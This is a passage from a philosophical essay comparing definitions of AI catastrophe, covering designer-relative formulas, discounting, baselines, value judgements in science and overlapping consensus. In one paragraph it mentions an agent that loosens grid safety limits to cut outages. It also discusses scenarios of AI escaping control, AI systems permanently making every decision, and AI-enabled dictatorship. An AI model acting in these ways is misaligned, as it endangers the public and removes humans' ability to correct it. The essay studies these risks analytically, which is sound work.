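The doctor and the campaigner can agree about everything that will happen in B. The dictator's figure is above 100% because he would rather see his country in ruins than governed by his enemies. Such a preference is plausible, since Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and railways in March 1945 as the Allies advanced.

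Marklund and colleagues can accept the third verdict, because by "catastrophic" they mean catastrophic from the designer's perspective. Liberation is a disaster for the dictator, but the interests of the millions of people he governs count in the formula only if he cares about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory, on which such formulas rest, gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable.

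Mathematical definitions of ordinary harm have the same gap. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) mentions a parent who refuses to give a child ice cream, and allows the parent's view of what is good for the child to determine whether the refusal was harmful. That seems right in this case, because parents often know better than their children and usually love them. But a company that builds an AI system has a much weaker claim to decide what is good for everyone else.

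Marklund and colleagues' earlier paper describes a less extreme case, in which an agent writes software for an electricity grid. The operator rewards it for reducing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a huge blackout. In a week without power, an operator that cared only about revenue would lose about 2% of a year's sales, but a patient on a ventilator at home might die. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom. The same is true of whether its performance is catastrophic.

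### Moral premises in the formula

The blank can hold almost any preferences, but the rest of the formula still involves moral choices, such as rewarding only states. A designer who thinks it wrong to seize power, even with good results, can express this only if the state includes a record of how the rulers gained power. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that rewards of this general kind can't represent some preferences. Suppose a voter wants two parties to take turns in office and doesn't mind which goes first. If each state records only who governs now, the value of alternating is a weighted average of the values of permanent rule by each party, so it can't be higher than both.

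Discounting is another. At γ = 0.99 a year, everything after the next 200 years gets 13% of the total weight. Suppose a designer values only the existence of human beings, not that of the AI successors in outcome C. Humans die out in C after two centuries, so even for this designer C would undo only about 13% of the difference. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Others, including the economist Kenneth Arrow, have replied that without it people might have to save most of their income for generations who will probably be richer. Marklund and colleagues need some discounting to keep the sum of an endless series of rewards finite, but γ can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. At 0.99999 a year, C would undo 99.8% of the difference.

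The baseline is the future that would follow from the present if the designer did nothing, so leaving the world on its present course never counts as a loss. By this definition, a designer who shelves an agent that would have ended malaria has caused no catastrophe, whereas Ord thinks that preserving today's world could be a catastrophe. The baseline also depends on what other people will do. If a rival's AI system is about to reduce the value of the future from 100 to 28, a designer whose own agent would reduce it to 28 causes no loss relative to the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likewise measures harm against a default action, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats choosing the default as more complicated than choosing whose preferences to use.

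Finally, the definition applies to an average over possible futures and not to the one that happens. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of raising the value of the future to 110 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 10. Its performance is

0.99 × 110 + 0.01 × 10 = 109,

which is above the baseline. If the unlucky 1% comes about, civilisation may lie in ruins, but the agent's performance was not catastrophic. Paul Christiano started from the opposite attitude in *learning with catastrophes*, where a catastrophe is something so bad that we won't accept it "even a single time". That definition also depends on someone's values, because "we" have to agree on what we won't accept, but it doesn't let a good average make up for a small chance of ruin.

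### When people need one verdict

Stating whose values a verdict relies on lets other people check and challenge them. In *An American Dilemma*, his study of race relations in the United States, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944) argued that unstated value premises let in hidden biases, and that stating them helps readers criticise both the premises and the conclusions. Practical conclusions then hold only if one accepts the premises. Myrdal thought researchers shouldn't choose their premises arbitrarily and should ideally work with several sets. An AI company could do the same by publishing the verdict on a new agent for several imaginary designers, including some who disagree with its management.

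A conditional verdict is less useful to people who have to act together. A court can't just tell a company that its agent was catastrophic for the campaigner but not for the doctor. One solution would be to treat humanity as the designer, as Cross and colleagues in effect do when they refer to "the human value function", but people want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of people's stated preferences about chatbots, concludes that the idea of a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". People may agree more about catastrophes than about chatbots, though outcome B suggests they don't always.

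Even people who want the same things may not be able to act as one designer if they differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone torn between work and play. The playful side gets 0.5 from each day of play and discounts by half each day. The diligent side gets 0.3 from each day of work and discounts by a tenth. Adding the two together, working forever is worth 3.0, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth

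0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2.

The best plan is therefore to start work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same answer the next day, so the person plays forever, which is worth only 1.0. Pitis proved that no standard reward function avoids such problems in general while respecting everyone's preferences. A reward function that depends on past choices can avoid them. But a parliament using Marklund and colleagues' formula would have to add a record of those choices to the state, and would still have to decide how much weight to give each member's preferences.

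A court or the parties to a treaty could instead call an agent catastrophic only if it undid most of the difference for every designer on an agreed list. If the list contained the doctor and the campaigner, a world of randomly mixed atoms would count as catastrophic, but outcome B would not, because the doctor welcomes it. If the list also contained a cult that longs for the end of the world, even the mixed atoms might not count, so the parties would have to agree on whom to leave out.

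## What the definitions share and where they part

Nearly every definition of AI catastrophe would cover an AI system escaping its makers' control and releasing a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth after a painful illness. They differ on most other cases. The table applies fourteen definitions to the five test outcomes: 30 million deaths from a pathogen (A), AI systems that irreversibly make every major decision while people live well (B), voluntary extinction with happy AI successors (C), a permanent dictatorship with rising living standards (D), and 100,000 deaths from bad medical advice, 20 at a time (E). "Depends" means that people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the definition covers the outcome.

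| Definition | Are facts enough to apply it? | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies in five years | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction or million-year collapse by 2100 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Homo sapiens* disappears | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| California's catastrophic risk | Nearly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
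| OpenAI's severe harm | Nearly | Yes | No | No | No | Probably not |
| People cannot take control back | Nearly | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Humanity loses its influence over civilisation | Nearly | No | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Humanity, as a single agent, loses most of its options | Only with agreed weights | No | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| An AI system undoes most of what its designer values | Only with stated preferences | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
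| The EU's systemic risk | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's plain meaning | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Probably not |
| Lost potential | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
| Lost expected value | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |

### Facts and missed cases

The first six definitions measure deaths, damage or survival, and people can apply them almost entirely by establishing facts. Applying each of them to outcomes B to E gives 24 answers, only one of which is a clear yes. The last four definitions explicitly require moral judgement, and none of them rules out B, C or D. Definitions that are easier to apply using facts alone seem to miss more of outcomes B to E.

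Anyone who wants a definition that a court or a forecaster can use now will tend to choose one based on deaths and financial losses. B and D involve neither, so such a definition excludes them.

The pattern is much weaker for the other outcomes. California's definition excludes E because it counts one incident at a time and leaves out simple errors. A rule that added up all the deaths from one product would be just as factual and would cover E. Most of the value-based definitions exclude both E, with 100,000 deaths, and A, with 30 million, because these losses are tiny relative to humanity's whole future. A definition that leaves room for moral judgement can therefore still exclude 30 million deaths. The pattern is reversed for outcome C, which only the narrowest factual definition of extinction clearly covers.

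The clearest exception is the test of whether people could take control back, which is nearly factual yet covers both B and D. But it also covers an irrevocable treaty that gives an AI system one narrow power. So a factual definition can avoid missing cases, but it may then wrongly include others.

A definition could list five kinds of catastrophe, with a factual description of each. Facts alone would settle whether an event fit the list, but the definition would miss any sixth kind. California's vetoed bill covered unforeseen kinds with the phrase "of comparable severity", which requires a moral judgement to apply. The trade-off is therefore between settling cases by fact and covering cases that nobody foresaw.

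### Where moral judgements enter

A moral judgement can influence a definition in at least eight places:

- **Who counts:** the conscious successors in outcome C are survivors under some definitions and not under others.
- **Which harms:** California counts lost property but not lost liberty.
- **How harms add up:** a single-incident rule gives no weight to deaths that come 20 at a time.
- **Threshold:** California's legislators moved the line from 100 victims to 50.
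- **Period:** a five-year window can leave out 5 billion deaths spread over 40 years.
- **Baseline:** outcome B is a great loss of power compared with the present but much better than extinction.
- **Permanence:** a requirement that the loss last forever excludes a short period of torture on an astronomical scale.
- **Exemptions:** California leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

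Some differences between the definitions are easier to overlook than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites a classification of AI harms whose eleven dimensions include severity, reversibility, timeframe and the type of entity harmed, but not baselines or exemptions.

Drafters can't avoid these choices by leaving out time limits or exemptions. Without a time limit, a definition gives a death in 200 years the same weight as a death tomorrow, which people who discount the future will reject. Without exemptions, it treats an army defending its country like a terrorist group.

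### Mixed claims about catastrophe

Like catastrophe, health and unemployment are subjects of research whose definitions contain a moral judgement. Defining unemployment, for example, requires a view about who is out of work involuntarily. Alexandrova calls empirical claims about such subjects "mixed claims".

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. One is "imposition", in which researchers build in a view that the people they study have good reasons to reject. Cremer and Kemp in effect accuse Bostrom of this when they object to classifying a fair and sustainable billion-year future as an existential catastrophe. The other is "inattention", in which researchers don't notice that they have made a judgement. Legislators can be inattentive too. The California committee that halved the threshold for the number of victims listed the change among technical and cleanup amendments.

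She proposes three rules to guard against these dangers:

1. Expose the judgement, and acknowledge that there are alternatives.
2. Check whether the claim holds whichever side of the dispute is right.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

The second rule can prevent a lot of argument, because people can accept a finding that holds under every definition without choosing between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, for example, the concerned group gave a higher probability than the sceptics under all four definitions of disaster. But the claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons doesn't meet this rule, since superforecasters ranked the two differently for extinction and for the death of a tenth of humanity.

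Alexandrova's model for the third rule is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they were complete. The final measure combined subjective items, such as happiness and a sense of meaning, with objective ones, such as life expectancy. Alexandrova would go further and have scholars, the researchers who collect the data, policymakers and a representative sample of those affected discuss the options together and vote.

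Consultation is harder for AI catastrophes because they could affect everyone on Earth. Many of the people with the most at stake in outcomes B and D have not been born. Before the meeting began, the organisers would also have to decide who counts, including whether anyone should speak for animals or for future AI systems.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) doubts that new rules are needed, because conditional claims ("if this is what catastrophe means, then...") already make the judgement visible. Alexandrova objects that researchers can't investigate every definition and need values to choose among them. Peters answers that they might choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet.

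That answer works well for one study but less well for a whole field. If every survey counts deaths because they are easy to verify, a government will have dozens of forecasts about pandemics and almost none about permanent dictatorship, even if every forecaster had a morally neutral reason for counting deaths. Conditional claims are still the best way to report a result, but they don't ensure that researchers ask about everything people have reason to fear.

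### How much evidence is enough?

A definition can be entirely factual and still leave a moral judgement to whoever has to act on it. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make such judgements as part of their work. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic test, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

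AI companies face the same problem when they test a new model. Suppose the tests suggest a probability *p* that the model could help an amateur start a pandemic. Let F be the cost of holding back a safe model and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Someone who minimises the expected cost will hold the model back if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If M is 99 times F, the company should hold the model back at any probability above 1%. If M is only nine times F, it should do so above 10%. Two managers who agree that *p* is 5% will therefore make opposite decisions if one thinks a pandemic would be 99 times as bad as a delay and the other thinks it would be nine times as bad, even if they use the same definition of catastrophe.

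Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, whereas both can use a probability.

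Forecasters already follow this advice. The LEAP survey reports the probability of an event and leaves readers to decide what to do about it. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which raises the same question again. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view.

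The practical difficulties are at least as serious. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results. Stephen John (2015) argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the UN's climate panel, which states its uncertainty carefully, has to "translate" its claims.

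Ward and Creel (*To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, 2024) think most advice would be useless if advisers hedged so heavily that no serious doubt remained. Scientists could be almost certain that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, but no government could plan with that range. A forecast that AI will kill between zero and 8 billion people by 2100 would also be almost certainly correct and no more helpful.

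Rudner's argument concerns how sure people should be before they act, and any answer to that is compatible with any definition of catastrophe. California's threshold of 50 victims is still factual even though officials must also judge which risks are "material". Jeffrey's reply avoids moral judgement only when the hypothesis contains no moral term, as in his example that a vaccine contains no live virus. A forecaster who reports a 5% probability that humanity will lose its potential leaves the decision to others but has already made a moral judgement about what that potential is.

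Jeffrey's example also suggests that one definition of catastrophe can't serve every purpose. Like the doctor and the vet, a state that wants incident reports and a foundation that wants to protect distant generations have different purposes, so a single threshold would serve at least one of them badly. This makes OpenAI's use of two definitions look more sensible.

### Agreement without shared reasons

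People who can't agree on a theory may still agree on what to do in a particular case. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could reach an "overlapping consensus", supporting the same basic political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He distinguished this from a truce between Catholics and Protestants who tolerate each other only because neither side is strong enough to win. Such a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power, but people with their own moral reasons for toleration should keep to it even when they could win.

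Rawls's consensus concerns the principles of a whole society. Sunstein (1995) is less ambitious, observing in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges often agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein's lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends". For example, a utilitarian, a Kantian and a Muslim can all support a law against helping terrorists make nerve gas, on grounds of welfare, respect for persons and God's commands respectively.

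People also sometimes agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", and leave the details for later, as Sunstein (2007) points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. Anthropic's "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk works like this. Such phrases help people write constitutions and treaties together. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that in the late 1940s, supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

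Neither kind of agreement is a reliable guide to new cases. Suppose two legislators agree that outcome A is a catastrophe, one mainly because of the number of deaths and the other mainly because a weapon was used. They can write a law about pathogens together without discovering this difference. When outcome E occurs, with 100,000 deaths and no weapon, the first will want the law to cover it and the second may not. Informed people don't even agree on whether outcome B is bad.

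### Several measures side by side

A government could also publish several factual measures without combining them. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly defines extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment separately, and notes that a world may avoid one without avoiding the others.

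A yearly report on AI might give the number of deaths AI caused, the largest loss of life in one incident, the median country's life satisfaction, and how many of the ten largest economies are under authoritarian rule. In outcome D, both death figures could be near zero and life satisfaction could be rising while all ten economies were authoritarian. This report would please someone who cares only about welfare and horrify someone who cares about freedom, but they could at least argue from the same figures.

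If a policy improves some of the figures and worsens none, nobody needs to decide how much each one matters. But most important policies will improve some and worsen others. Legislators would also have to decide how many of the figures must be bad before a legal duty applies. If one were enough, a fall in life satisfaction after a recession caused by AI might count as an AI catastrophe. If all four had to be bad, none of the five test outcomes would qualify.

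Separate measures therefore suit advice and public debate better than law. Even then, someone has to choose which harms the report covers, and any it omits will be easy to forget.

### A core that nearly everyone accepts

The remaining proposal is to base policy on events that are terrible under almost every moral view. The obvious candidate is the sudden killing of billions of people. For example, an AI-designed weapon might kill half of humanity within a few weeks and leave the survivors struggling to find food and medical care.

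| Moral view | What makes the event terrible | Possible reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The dead lose decades of happiness and the survivors are miserable | Farm animals might suffer less |
| Person-affecting views | Billions of existing people lose their lives | None |
| Kantian and rights-based views | The killers wrong every victim | An accident that nobody could foresee might wrong no one |
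| Views that give priority to suffering | Billions feel pain, fear, grief and hunger | The dead will never suffer again |
| Benatar's view that being born is a harm | Killing harms people who already exist | The victims will have no more children |
| Epicureanism | The dying and the survivors suffer | Death itself is no harm to the dead |
| The major religions | The killing of innocent people is a grave sin | Some sects would welcome the end of the world |

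The reservation about animals is serious because people slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in a factory farm. A utilitarian who counts animals' suffering heavily might conclude that the world would contain more happiness, on balance, with half as many people. But hardly anyone who takes this argument seriously wants to kill people. Todd May, for example, distinguished preventing future lives from ending the lives of people who have much to lose by dying.

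Reasonable people may deny that the event would make the world worse overall, but almost none deny that it would be terrible for its victims, wrong to cause and important to prevent. Policy can rest on this second judgement alone. The agreement is an overlapping consensus, though about one event rather than the full political theory Rawls had in mind.

Fewer people would agree that the outcome was catastrophic if everyone on Earth died instantly and painlessly. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes, and in this case nobody would be left to grieve or go hungry. People who care mainly about suffering would also have much less reason for concern. Parfit thought that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of nearly everyone, but more people would agree that the smaller disaster is catastrophic, because it would leave survivors to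 suffer.

The consensus also doesn't explain why the threshold for policy should be billions of deaths. The reasons in the table apply almost as well to the 30 million victims of outcome A and the 100,000 of outcome E. Moral views that agree about killing billions also agree that these deaths are terrible, but they disagree about how such deaths compare with other losses and which ones deserve special laws. Their agreement about billions of deaths doesn't settle either question.

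### Who loses if policy stops there

A policy limited to the sudden killing of billions would leave out many of the people whom other definitions cover. The patients in outcome E would have to rely on ordinary medical regulation. People made infertile by an engineered virus would fall outside the core because the virus killed nobody, and so would the descendants they would otherwise have had. If software minds can suffer, the policy would also not cover the torture of an astronomical number of them if no human died.

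People in outcomes B and D would lose the most, because their loss is permanent. Under the policy, a worker who thinks that AI systems should never govern people would see this conviction treated as a private opinion, while the fear of a pandemic led to laws and a budget. Leaving out disputed harms favours people who think those harms don't matter, even though it may look neutral.

The core can also be larger within one country than across the world. According to Ward and Creel, Rawls expected citizens to give reasons that others could share on constitutional essentials, including who has the right to vote. In Outcome D, everyone loses that right. Citizens of a democracy who disagree about religion and the value of future generations may still agree that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe, and they can write this into their law without a worldwide consensus.

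Supporters of the core can reply that it is only a minimum. Governments that agree about little else could sign a treaty against AI-enabled mass killing, and each could pass broader laws at home. Such a treaty is worth having, because a broader one might never get enough signatures. But a ruler could comply with it and still use AI to stay in power forever.
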